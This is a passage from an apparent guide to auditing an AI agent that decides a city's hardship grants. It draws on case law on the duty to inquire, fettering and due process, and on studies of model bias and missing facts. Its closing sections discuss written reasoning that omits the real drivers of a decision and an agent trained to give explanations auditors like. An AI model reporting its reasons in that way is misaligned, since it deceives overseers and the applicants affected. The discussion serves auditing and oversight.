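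Small samples are a more common obstacle. The city keeps 200 past applications for testing new versions of the agent. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the pairs flip, testing a single factor on 200 pairs can reliably detect only effects of about nine points or more. The auditor would miss most effects of the size Arcuschin and colleagues found.

Testing an AI agent also requires more careful editing than testing a model that reads one document. If the auditor changes the applicant's income on the form but not in the bank statements, the agent may refuse the application because the two disagree. The auditor has to change the income everywhere it appears in the files the agent could open.

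### The mirror test: factors the agent ignored

An auditor can use the same method to find a compulsory factor that the agent ignored, by changing that factor and checking whether the decision changes. If someone with £2,000 of rent arrears is no more likely to get a hardship grant than someone with none, the agent may not be weighing arrears at all.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which models could inspect safety evidence or skip it. The researchers predicted how changes to the situation would affect that choice. When they raised the severity of the possible harm, 79% to 100% of the selected cases moved as predicted, depending on the model. When they removed the cost of getting the evidence, 91% to 100% did. Changes to the probability of harm were not decisive. An auditor would want to investigate a result like this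 last one if a company's policy required its agent to weigh how likely an accident was.

The auditor can make the change by removing the evidence about a factor or by neutralising it so that it favours neither option, a distinction drawn in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026). Removing the rent statement might make the agent refuse because a document is missing, whereas a statement showing no arrears avoids that problem. The paper also tracks whether the model's stated reason changes as well as its choice. If the agent starts mentioning arrears but never changes its decision, it may be listing them without weighing them.

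The auditor should use borderline applications for this test. A millionaire will not get a hardship grant with or without rent arrears, so that case can't show whether the agent takes arrears into account.

A confidence interval is more informative than a significance test, because a non-significant result may mean that the sample was too small rather than that the agent ignored the factor. Suppose the auditor adds £2,000 of arrears to 300 borderline applications, and nine people gain a grant while eight lose one. The grant rate rises by about a third of a percentage point, with an interval from roughly −2.4 to 3.0 points. The auditor can reasonably conclude that large arrears hardly affect this agent's decisions.

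### What the statistics cannot settle

No test can show that a factor is forbidden. A hardship grant policy intends rent arrears to have a large effect on decisions, but even a one-point effect of religion is a fault. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, and they advise auditing a detected factor further rather than treating it as a finding of discrimination. Yang and colleagues likewise measure how sensitive a model is to a factor, not whether it should be.

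The auditor must answer this question from the grant of authority, and some answers will be debatable. For example, the hardship agent might favour applications written in a formal tone. If formal applications also contain more evidence of need, the agent may be weighing the evidence. If the preference remains when the evidence is identical, it is hard to justify, because people in a crisis do not always write well. In *State Farm*, the US Supreme Court likewise tied forbidden factors to what Congress had intended.

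Substitutes for a forbidden factor are harder to judge. An agent might not respond to an applicant's religion but still favour postcodes where most people share a particular religion. The auditor can add postcode to the list of factors, but still has to decide whether the agent had a legitimate reason to use it, such as higher rents in that area.

The statistics also cannot fully show whether an agent weighed a factor or only mentioned it. Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as cited if the model dismisses it as irrelevant, but not if the model merely repeats it from the input. The model that applied this rule agreed with human judges in 84% of 100 sampled cases, and its mistakes were mostly finding citations where the judges saw none. A wider problem is that written reasoning may not reflect how a model decides, which also affects the duty to give true reasons.

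The auditor should therefore combine the paired tests with the log. If a compulsory factor appears only in a document the agent never opened, the agent cannot have weighed it. If the agent opened the document and its decisions change when the factor changes, it probably weighed the factor.

The difficult case is an agent that discusses arrears in every refusal, even though arrears never affect its decisions. Courts let decision-makers choose how much weight to give each relevant factor, so this could be lawful if the agent has a sensible explanation, for example that the landlord has agreed to wait for the rent. But that explanation can only fit some applicants. If arrears make no difference for any applicant, the agent is probably mentioning them without weighing them.

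The log shows that the agent decided without the father's third bank statement, so an auditor doesn't need statistics to establish that. Whether the agent should have tried again or asked him for another copy depends on how much it was required to find out before refusing.

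## Did it find out enough and consider the individual case?

The hardship agent refused the father three minutes after his third bank statement failed to open. Under English law, a public body should make reasonable inquiries before it decides, although it has a lot of latitude about how. Anyone with discretion should also consider the individual case instead of applying a fixed rule whatever the applicant says. Failures to meet these two duties often occur together, because an agent that follows a fixed rule has little reason to look for facts the rule ignores.

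### The right question and reasonable steps

Lawyers call the duty to inquire the *Tameside* duty, after a dispute about grammar schools, which choose their pupils by ability. In November 1975, the Secretary of State for Education approved Tameside council's plan to abolish its five grammar schools. The opposition won control of the council in May 1976 and decided to keep the schools for the time being. The council then had to select pupils for 240 of about 3,000 places before September. The Secretary of State ordered it to carry out the old plan.

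He could do so only if he was satisfied that the council was acting "unreasonably", meaning in a way that no sensible council would. All five judges in the House of Lords ruled against him in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976). His department had pointed to staff appointments, building contracts and course planning under the old plan, but Lord Wilberforce considered these points "completely exploded" by the council's evidence. The remaining issue was the selection of pupils, which teachers' unions had threatened not to help with.

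Lord Diplock asked whether the Secretary of State had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the unions' threat made it unreasonable for the council even to try. Nothing in the Secretary of State's letter suggested that he had considered this, or whether head teachers would keep refusing once they knew that he would not stop the plan. Lord Diplock decided the case on the ground that the Secretary of State had asked the wrong question. Huq adds that the Secretary of State had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

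An AI agent can fail in either way. Under the policy, the hardship agent must decide whether the father is in exceptional hardship. If it tries to decide whether he is honest instead, it could read every document in the file and still not answer the right question. The auditor should therefore write down the question the agent must answer under the policy before checking how much evidence it collected.

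### How much inquiry is enough

The limits of the duty come from a case about the bones of Richard III, which archaeologists found under a car park in Leicester. The archaeologists' licence to dig provided for his reburial in Leicester Cathedral. A group whose supporters included distant relatives of the king wanted the Secretary of State for Justice to reconsider the burial place after a public consultation, with York Minster as an alternative.

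In *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd -v- The Secretary of State for Justice & Others* (2014), the High Court rejected the claim. It first established that the Secretary of State knew the Queen and the Church of England were content with Leicester. Press coverage and a parliamentary debate had also made the arguments for York familiar. The relatives were 16 to 18 generations removed, and the king's family might have millions of living descendants. The court then asked whether any reasonable decision-maker with that information could have gone ahead without finding out more. It held that one could, even if further inquiries might have been desirable.

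The judgment also summarizes principles from earlier cases. The decision-maker, not the court, chooses how to inquire and how thoroughly. Missing information matters only if it is so central that deciding without it would be irrational. But the wider the discretion, the more important it is to have all the relevant material. "Exceptional hardship" gives the agent fairly wide discretion. The judges also warned against using the duty to inquire to bring in consultation "by the back door", because the right to respond before a decision has its own test.

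Whether the agent should have tried to read the father's third bank statement depends on why it refused him. If it suspected that he had money elsewhere, that statement was the obvious place to look, and no reasonable official would have refused him without trying to read it. If the agent thought that a broken cooker could never amount to exceptional hardship, the statement would have made no difference, and the fault is more likely that it applied a fixed rule.

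The time it takes to find out matters too. The agent could have retried opening the file within seconds, so it had no good excuse for not trying. Asking the father for another copy might have taken a day or two, which is still reasonable when the alternative is refusing him. The same delay would be harder to justify if the agent had been about to pay him £380 on strong evidence from the other two statements.

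### Robodebt and averaged income

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to recover social security payments it believed it had overpaid, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The system, known as Robodebt, took a person's income from tax records, averaged it across fortnights, and treated the average as the person's actual income for each fortnight.

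A simplified example with invented benefit rates shows what goes wrong. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights, she earns nothing and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$300 in the same fortnight.

- Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights.
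- With earnings of A$1,000, her benefit would fall by (1,000 − 300) × 0.5 = A$350 a fortnight.
- The system therefore calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$350 = A$4,550.

She was entitled to every payment and owes nothing. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and did not report it would have the same average but would owe the money. The average was therefore a reason to ask for payslips, but it could not replace them.

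Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes how this happened to its client Deanna Amato. The government replaced the fortnightly income she had reported with averaged tax data and claimed she owed A$2,754. It wrote to her old address, added a penalty when she did not reply, and seized her tax refund before she knew about the debt. She went to court, and the government recalculated the debt as A$1.48, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database.

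In November 2019, the Federal Court made orders in her favour. Its accompanying statement said the available material did not justify the conclusion that she had received benefits she was not entitled to. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported that the government had conceded the week before the hearing was due, and that both sides agreed to the orders. There was therefore no contested hearing, but the fault is clear from the arithmetic.

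Officials had also failed to check the method itself. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a judgment on a new settlement for the people affected, lists among its subjects a "fiasco in public administration" and the failure of ministers and public servants to find out that the scheme was unlawful. An auditor who looked only at individual files might have concluded that each was missing a few payslips and overlooked the problem with the method.

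### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa used a similar shortcut for its Social Relief of Distress grant, which paid R370 a month (about US$23) to people with no income and no other grant. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an automated system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases, and any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. Under regulations passed in April 2022, people could apply only online, and in many cases the system's decision was final.

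The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, though the online-only process and other changes probably account for some of the drop. In January 2025, the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal listed the case for hearing on 25 August 2026.

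The hardship agent could easily make the same mistake. If a bank statement shows a £600 deposit one week before the application, the agent should find out what the money was before treating it as income.

### Does the duty extend to the AI system?

In Robodebt and the South African case, a person's file was incomplete and the method for filling the gap was unreliable. Huq argues that the *Tameside* duty covers both problems. An official who relies on an AI recommendation should investigate both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How far the official must investigate depends on the statute and on how heavily the decision relies on the system.

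*Automation bias*, people's tendency to let a computer's output replace their own checking, is a practical reason to want a duty to inquire. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) traces the idea to research on cockpit crews and quotes a 1996 definition of it as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An official with this bias stops inquiring where the *Tameside* duty requires inquiry.

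Huq reports that Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, would make the duty to inquire more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Under the usual standard, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority would have thought its inquiries sufficient. Craig doubts that this is strict enough, and suggests as one alternative more searching review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the usual standard is adequate, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about that system becomes central to a rational decision.

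Suppose the contractor tells the city that its duplicate detector is "tested and accurate" but gives no figures, and the city asks nothing more. On Huq's approach, the auditor would ask whether any reasonable city could have been satisfied with that. Some might have been, particularly if the agent used a warning only as a reason to look up the earlier application. The error rate matters much more if the agent refuses people on the warning alone. If 20 of every 100 warnings were wrong, nearly all of those 20 people would lose a grant because of a mistake that nobody looked for. On Craig's approach, the auditor could find the assurance inadequate without showing that every reasonable city would have rejected it.

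Huq's argument needs less change to the law, but a claimant has to show that the missing information was central, which is difficult without knowing how the system works. An auditor can usually find out how it works, and a city can agree to a stricter standard than a court would impose. For emergency money, the city should probably adopt Craig's standard and ask for measured error rates before it relies on any warning. It should also ask for the hardship agent's own error rates, since usually no official checks the agent's decisions before they reach the applicant.

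### Models that decide without the facts

Language models are weak at noticing when a file is incomplete. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning When Not to Decide*. They worked with Colorado's labour department, which gave them its training materials for officials who decide unemployment claims. They wrote 250 questions and left out one to four facts that the decision depended on in 56% of them, so the correct answer to those was "inconclusive". Every system received the same statutes and official guidance.

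The table shows the share of correct answers, first with a short standard prompt and then with detailed instructions, including one to withhold a decision when critical facts were missing.

| System | Complete cases, standard prompt | Incomplete cases, standard prompt | Complete cases, detailed instructions | Incomplete cases, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
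| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | Not reported | Not reported |

With the standard prompt, the systems on average recognised only 15% of the incomplete cases as incomplete. They did worst when a single fact was missing, which is probably the most common situation in real files. Their guesses were also skewed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

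The detailed instructions helped, but they made GPT 5.2 too cautious, so it got fewer complete cases right. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many files are incomplete. If one file in five is incomplete, the instructed GPT 5.2 would be right about 72% of the time and the instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 81%. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which human officials sought more facts in 87% of unemployment claims. At that rate, the instructed GPT 5.2 would be right about 87% of the time and the instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 50%. These percentages treat a needless question and a wrongful refusal as equally bad, though a needless question is usually less harmful.

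The researchers' own system, SPEC, got 89% of both kinds of case right. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses three agents. The first lists everything the law requires for a decision. The second marks each requirement as satisfied or unaddressed, and quotes the relevant passage for those it marks satisfied. The third reviews the work of the first two and can overrule it. The system decides only if every critical requirement has support. Otherwise it names the missing facts. When the researchers merged the second and third agents, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70%.

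This is strong evidence that the weakness existed and that setting up a model differently can reduce it. It is weaker evidence about the hardship agent. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the researchers designed both SPEC and the questions around the same official guides. They also removed facts cleanly, whereas real files contain ambiguous or conflicting evidence. They did not test interactive use, so the results do not show whether an agent that can write to the applicant would do so.

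### Removing a necessary fact

An auditor can run a similar experiment on the city's agent, as follows:

1. **Choose a fact that matters.** Two officials decide a past application with the fact filled in each way, for example with £50 in the bank and with £5,000. If they would reach the same decision both times, the fact is not central enough for this test.
2. **Remove it everywhere.** This includes any copies, such as a bank statement's closing balance on the application form.
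3. **Run both versions.** A copy of the agent that cannot make payments or contact anyone decides the complete file and the incomplete one. The complete files catch an agent that asks questions about everything.
4. **Record the response.** The agent may find the fact or ask for it, refer the case to an official, or guess.
5. **Answer its questions.** If the agent asks, the auditor supplies a favourable answer in one run and an unfavourable one in another. An agent that reaches the same decision both times was only going through the motions.

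Suppose the auditor does this with 50 applications and gets these results.

| What the agent did | Complete file | Necessary fact missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decided without inquiring | 46 | 19 |
| Found the fact or asked for it | 1 | 22 |
| Referred the case to an official | 3 | 9 |

The agent guessed in 19 of the 50 incomplete cases, or 38%. With so few files, the true rate could be from about a quarter to a half, but even a quarter would be a serious fault. If 16 of the 19 guesses were refusals, the agent is also treating missing evidence as evidence against the applicant. Its four unnecessary stops on complete files are a minor problem by comparison.

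These results do not show that the agent wronged any particular resident. To find out, the auditor should search the logs for real refusals in which a document was missing or failed to open, including the father's, and ask whether a reasonable official could have decided each case without the document. The auditor should also look for payments the agent made on a guess, because the duty to inquire applies to those too, although they are less likely to produce a complaint.

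### British Oxygen and the rule against fettering

An agent can collect every relevant fact and still fetter its discretion by following a fixed rule under which most of them don't affect the decision. The leading English authority, the House of Lords' decision in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), allows more use of rules than the term "fettering" suggests.

Under the Industrial Development Act 1966, the government could pay businesses a grant of 20% of what they spent on new machinery, or 40% in some areas. Officials refused grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen delivered gas in cylinders that cost about £20 each. It had spent over £4 million on them in three years, so the rule could have cost it at least £800,000 in grants. The company argued that the Minister could not bind himself in advance with such a rule.

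Lord Reid, with whom the other judges agreed in the result, said that a department that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly develop a policy, perhaps one "so precise that it could well be called a rule". He saw no objection to such a policy as long as the department is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". It need not hold a hearing. The officials had carefully considered everything the company told them, so they had not fettered their discretion, even though they had not changed their minds.

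Lord Reid had also found no guidance in the Act on when to refuse a grant. The hardship policy does state a test, so it gives the agent less freedom. A rule that people with more than £1,000 in savings are not in exceptional hardship may be a sensible way to apply that test to most applicants, but the rule cannot replace the test. The agent can treat the £500 limit as absolute without fettering its discretion, because the city put that limit in the policy.

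### What fixed rules are good for

People who apply for the same grant in the same circumstances can reasonably expect the same answer, and a fixed rule is the simplest way to provide it. Sales notes that English courts increasingly accept the benefits of applying a policy consistently, provided that it allows for unusual cases. In some circumstances, an individual has a right to have a public body decide their case under its adopted policy. Automated systems could help with consistency, because no official can compare each application with thousands of earlier ones.

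Sales is nevertheless wary of using such systems for discretionary decisions, because they tend to apply rigid criteria and an applicant may raise something relevant that nobody trained the system to consider. Sales suggests that the rule against fettering may therefore restrict AI to helping officials, for example by flagging cases for closer attention. An official would need the authority and competence to change the result, and would have to consider all the relevant data. Sales also thinks AI is poorly suited, at least for now, to evaluative judgements such as whether someone is "of good character". Whether hardship is exceptional is arguably a judgement of the same kind.

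This concern applies more to a system like South Africa's than to the hardship agent, which may be more likely to treat similar people differently than to treat everyone identically. The auditor should test for both problems by running some ordinary applications ten times each. If the agent grants an application in seven runs and refuses it in three, a clearer rule would probably make its decisions fairer.

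### Presenting a case the policy did not foresee

Suppose the contractor's standing instructions tell the agent to refuse anyone with more than £1,000 in savings. The auditor writes four versions of an application for a broken boiler:

- The applicant has no savings.
- She has £1,400 that she can withdraw at any time.
- She has £1,400 in a joint account that her former partner has blocked, and she encloses a letter from the bank confirming this.
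- She has £1,400 that she can withdraw, and she mentions that she has lived in her house for thirty years.

The agent can lawfully refuse the second version under the rule. In the third, the savings are useless to her, so the agent has to consider whether the rule should apply. The fourth contains a personal detail irrelevant to whether she can pay for the boiler. If the agent makes an exception because of that detail, it is applying the policy inconsistently.

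A refusal of the third version does not prove fettering, since British Oxygen's officials also listened and then refused. The auditor should check whether the agent opened the bank's letter, whether its reasons deal with the blocked account, and whether it considered referring the case. A reply that merely repeats the savings limit suggests fettering. To be more certain, the auditor can write 20 such cases, each with different unusual facts that would lead experienced officials to make an exception. If the agent refuses every one and cites the limit, it is treating the limit as absolute.

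The city could keep the savings rule but tell the agent to apply it unless the applicant gives a reason not to, and to refer the case to an official if the agent is unsure. Most decisions would remain quick and predictable, though officials would have to spend some time on the referred cases. The auditor should then repeat the test, because an agent may keep following the old rule despite the new wording.

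The father's log contains no instruction about cookers, but the agent might still have an unwritten rule against them. If it has refused all 31 applications for cookers in the past year while granting most of those for boilers and beds, the auditor should give it a cooker application with an unusually strong reason, such as a doctor's letter about a child who needs a special diet. If the agent grants this one, it probably refused the father because of his circumstances. If it refuses without mentioning the letter, no evidence from the father would have helped, including the third bank statement.

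## Were affected people heard and given the true reasons?

The father could not answer the duplicate warning in his file because nobody told him about it. He might have explained in one sentence that his brother, who lives at the same address, had applied the month before. Procedural fairness would have given him that chance, because it requires notice, an opportunity to respond and an unbiased decision-maker. The duty to give reasons applies after the decision is made, when the person has to work out whether it is worth challenging.

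### Notice, a response and an open mind

Notice tells people that a decision is coming and what counts against them. It has to be detailed enough for them to point out a mistake. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) lists what a public school must do, at a minimum, before it dismisses a teacher:

- tell the teacher the reason in enough detail to show any error in it;
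- name the witnesses and disclose their evidence;
- give the teacher a meaningful opportunity to respond within a reasonable time;
- hold the hearing before a tribunal that has some academic expertise and appears impartial.

Giving someone an opportunity to respond does not always require a hearing. For a small hardship grant, the agent could tell the applicant in a message that someone at the same address applied in May, and allow a few days for a reply. It has to do this before it decides.

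The rule against bias bars people from deciding a case if they have a stake in the outcome or have already made up their minds. An AI agent has no money of its own at stake, but the contractor that runs it might, for example if the city pays the contractor a share of what the fund saves.

A closed mind is harder to prove. Ascher and Lewis explain that a US official making rules can be disqualified for having an "unalterably closed mind", but they know of no case in which anyone has met that standard. They think AI could change this, because a system's instructions, or its tendency to agree with whoever wrote them, may leave it unable to question its starting assumptions. The blocked savings account in the fettering test is a good check for this.

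The auditor should also find out who handles complaints. If a second copy of the hardship agent reviews the decision to refuse the father under the same instructions, it only repeats the same process, and he does not get an impartial reviewer.

### How much process is due

Nobody would hold a three-day hearing over a £50 grant. US courts decide how much process the Constitution requires by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. The federal judge Winmill, in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, a 2016 decision about disability care in Idaho, sets them out:

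1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how much an extra safeguard would probably help;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

Suppose the hardship agent refuses 1,000 people a year, and a sample suggests that 100 of those refusals rest on a mistake the applicant could have corrected. Sending everyone a message about the evidence against them would cost £4 a case, or £4,000 in total, and would prevent 60 of the mistakes at about £67 each. A telephone hearing for everyone would cost £60 a case, or £60,000 in total, and would prevent 75. Preventing the 15 extra mistakes would therefore cost another £56,000, or about £3,700 each.

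With grants of up to £500, the message is clearly worth sending, but a hearing for everyone is hard to justify. The city could still offer a call to people who have trouble writing. Courts do not normally calculate like this, and a grant matters more to a family that cannot cook than its size suggests. But to use figures, the auditor has to state how much each safeguard would help, a step that is easy to skip.

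The *Mathews* balance is a useful audit criterion for any agent that decides about other people, although it does not bind a British city. Even in the United States, courts apply it only if the person has an interest that the Constitution protects, such as a job under contract or a benefit they already receive. A first-time applicant for a discretionary grant may not have one.

### Scores that nobody could check

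Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system owned by the software company SAS. The system compared the growth in students' test scores with the state average, divided each teacher's result by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty), and sorted the teachers into five bands. Teachers who scored below −2 were placed in the lowest band. The district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

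Teachers facing dismissal had the right to bring a representative, cross-examine witnesses and address the school board, but none of this let them check the score. SAS kept its algorithms secret even from the district, which did not verify the results. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would have, and still could not reproduce the scores. If the district found a mistake in one teacher's score, it would not promptly correct the mistake, because that would mean paying for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change everyone else's results.

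The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. They had been able to question the laboratory's director, but they could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court overturned the dismissals. The Houston judge thought the teachers had a stronger argument than the controllers in one respect, because drug tests are widely accepted, while experts were still debating whether scores like these measure good teaching.

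The district had asked for summary judgment, meaning a decision in its favour without a trial. The judge granted this on every claim except the one about unfair procedure, which remained undecided and could go to trial. The claims the district won included the one that the scores were an irrational way to judge teachers. The two sides later settled. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a teachers' union press release, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge.

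The district had argued that due process could not force SAS to reveal its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but said that the secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. If a public body cannot use a secret algorithm fairly, it should give up the policy, and the company can keep its secret.

Winmill found a compromise in a similar dispute. Idaho's health department used software to set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor scored each person's abilities and behaviour in a 20-page booklet, and a few points could change the budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at the booklet but could not copy the questions and answers or use it at an appeal hearing, because its publisher feared losing money and thought people might prepare for the questions.

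The judge applied the *Mathews* factors and concluded that the ban violated due process. The scores greatly affected people's care, and errors were likely because assessors copied numbers by hand from page to page. The publisher's worries were real, but the department could limit disclosure to the relevant pages, and a court order could keep them confidential.

The contractor's duplicate detector raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The father needs to know which earlier application it matched with his, but he does not need the detector's code. If that application contains his brother's private details, the city can give him only its date and address.

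### Notices that leave out the reason

Idaho also had trouble explaining its cuts. The software started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer on a form. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and then made further changes. When her budget fell, a notice giving only the new total would not have told her which answer to dispute.

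The department proposed three versions of its notice, and the trial court rejected each one. Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) summarises the appeal over an earlier version, in which the appeals court held that notices must contain the reasons for the intended action. The third version came close, but it let the assessor tick a single box saying that she had "observed or verified" a change, such as an improvement in a man's ability to dress. He knew what to dispute if she had watched him dress, but if she had relied on another person's comments, he could not tell from the notice where the claim came from. Winmill suggested separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", with a space to explain how the assessor had verified the change.

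An auditor can apply this to the hardship agent's letters. "Our records do not support your application" has the same fault as the ticked box, because the father cannot tell which record the agent means. He could respond if the agent instead wrote, "Our records show another application from your address on 3 May."

Sometimes the missing notice is about a change in the rules rather than one person's case. In January 2017, seven people who received care at home sued the Arkansas Department of Human Services in state court over the home-care algorithm mentioned earlier. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, they alleged that it had cut care hours by an average of 43%. The court stopped the department from using the method on them while the case continued.

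They won because of how the department had adopted the method. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* reports that in May 2018 the court found the public notice defective because it did not describe the nature and significance of the change. The court barred the department from using the method for anyone until it adopted the rule properly. The department then issued an emergency rule, and the state's supreme court held that this did not violate the terms of the injunction, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). In a related appeal, Womack (2019), in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, wrote for the same court that another new rule had left nothing to decide.

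The notice ruling is a precedent about announcing changes, which matters to a city that plans to give its agent a new savings limit. It therefore did not settle whether the algorithm gave people enough care.

### Appeals that people can use

Idaho's department estimated that its software would set inadequate budgets for 10% to 15% of people. It had started with the records of 3,512 participants, but so many had errors or gaps that only 733 could be used to build the tool. The department knew it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people received inadequate budgets.

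A good appeal process might have caught many of these mistakes. The department had abolished a procedure in which officials reconsidered some of the budgets and increased 62% of those they reviewed. That figure probably overstates the tool's overall error rate, because people with bad budgets were presumably more likely to ask for a review, but it shows that reviews were often worthwhile.

Instead, people could ask for an informal review, in which a manager raised the budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Nobody had defined the phrase, and people who lost were not told why. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian to help them. One service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice, let alone prepare a case.

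Winmill ordered the department to define the standard, to give reasons when it turned down a review, and to make sure a competent person had agreed to help each participant before it confirmed a cut. He also held that the tool was so unreliable that using it violated due process, but left the two sides to agree on how to fix it. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* says the state had still not introduced a fair system years after a 2016 settlement, and that the court appointed a special master, an outside expert, in 2024 to speed up the process. The organisation represents the participants, so it has a side in the dispute.

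For the hardship fund, a low number of complaints is weak evidence of fairness. Deanna Amato did not challenge her Robodebt notice at first because it went to an old address. The auditor should check whether letters arrived, whether people could understand them, and how often officials changed decisions on review. Checking a random sample of refusals will give a better estimate of the error rate than complaints alone.

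### The Italian criteria

In 2016, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts around the country. Some had to move to distant provinces even though there were vacancies in the ones they had asked for. They sued, and the country's highest administrative court dismissed the ministry's appeal in the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019). The court drew three principles from European law:

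- *Knowability:* people have a right to know that an automated process is making decisions about them, and to receive meaningful information about its logic.
- *Non-exclusivity:* where a decision significantly affects someone, a person must be able to check it and confirm or overrule it.
- *Non-discrimination:* the organisation must correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects.

The judges thought automation could make routine decisions faster and more impartial, and they saw no reason to ban it from discretionary ones. But they wanted the public body to be able to explain who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, which data it used and what priorities it followed. The explanation had to translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it. Like the Houston judge, they did not accept a supplier's secrecy as a reason to withhold this information. They reasoned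 that a company accepts transparency when it supplies tools for exercising public power.

The ministry said its algorithm only put its instructions into mathematical form. The court replied that the ministry had to prove this. The procedure was unlawful because nobody could understand how the algorithm had allocated the posts, so the teachers did not have to identify a particular rule that it had broken.

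An agent built on a language model would struggle to meet this standard if courts applied it literally. The city can publish the hardship policy and the agent's instructions, but no one can restate everything that happens inside the model as a legal rule. The court had in mind a procedure that ranked people by fixed criteria. A more workable version for an agent would require the city to explain each refusal well enough for the applicant to contest it and an official to overrule it. This requirement is weaker because it leaves some of the model's workings unexplained, so the auditor needs evidence that each explanation is true.

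### When someone has to give reasons

English law has no general duty to give reasons, although many statutes require them and fairness sometimes does. If a decision-maker gives none, a court may still draw its own conclusions, as Lord Pearce suggested in *Padfield*. The Italian judgment describes a broader European duty, under which a public body must hear people before it makes a decision that harms them, let them see its documents, and give its reasons. US agencies must also generally disclose the grounds on which they acted, as Ascher and Lewis explain.

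When a decision is fully automated, Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations, including private companies, to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 15 lets the affected person request this information, even after the decision. The Consiglio di Stato points out that a right the person can exercise is more useful than a duty the organisation must remember to carry out by sending a notice.

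The reasons also have to be genuine. An organisation may think of a better reason after someone complains. If the city now defended refusing the father by pointing to his £310 of arrears, the auditor should ask whether the arrears played any part in the original decision. An organisation may also give a *contrived* reason from the start, to support a decision it made for some other purpose.

Ascher and Lewis warn that officials may give contrived reasons when they adopt an AI system's text without thinking about it. Their example is a proposal by the US DOGE Service, a government cost-cutting team, to have AI draft repeals of federal rules and give a person 12 minutes to review each. The resulting document might contain a good argument that no official had considered. One-line rationales from ChatGPT, like those in the humanities grants case, raise the same doubt.

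### Can an agent report its own reasons?

An AI agent's stated reasons may be contrived even if nobody intends to deceive. Researchers call a model's written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what drove the answer. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece is affected by everything before it, so reasoning written before a decision can influence that decision. But the reasoning can leave out other influences, such as a word in the application that made a refusal more likely.

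The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* uses this to argue that AI may be beyond the reach of ordinary judicial review. Courts cannot see into officials' minds either, so they check procedures instead. The essay gives two reasons not to extend that compromise to AI. Agencies have to rely on people but can choose not to use AI. Officials also swear an oath, can report wrongdoing with legal protection, and know that their emails may become public, but none of these safeguards makes a model more candid.

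The bias tests by Arcuschin and colleagues support the sceptics, because the models' written reasoning often left out the factor that had changed the decision.

The argument is weaker as a case for ignoring the written reasoning altogether. An auditor can use that reasoning to choose which single fact to change when rerunning a decision. The reasoning can also contain admissions. If the hardship agent writes that the contractor's ranking rewards low spending and then refuses a borderline application, the auditor has good reason to investigate whether the ranking influenced the refusal, even though the text may leave out other influences. METR's investigators also examined agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face case.

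The auditor should therefore treat a forbidden factor in the agent's reasoning as good evidence of a fault, or at least as a reason to test for one. An explanation that mentions no such factor is much weaker evidence that there was no fault. It is even weaker if the contractor has trained the agent to write explanations that auditors like, because the training may change the explanations without changing the decisions.

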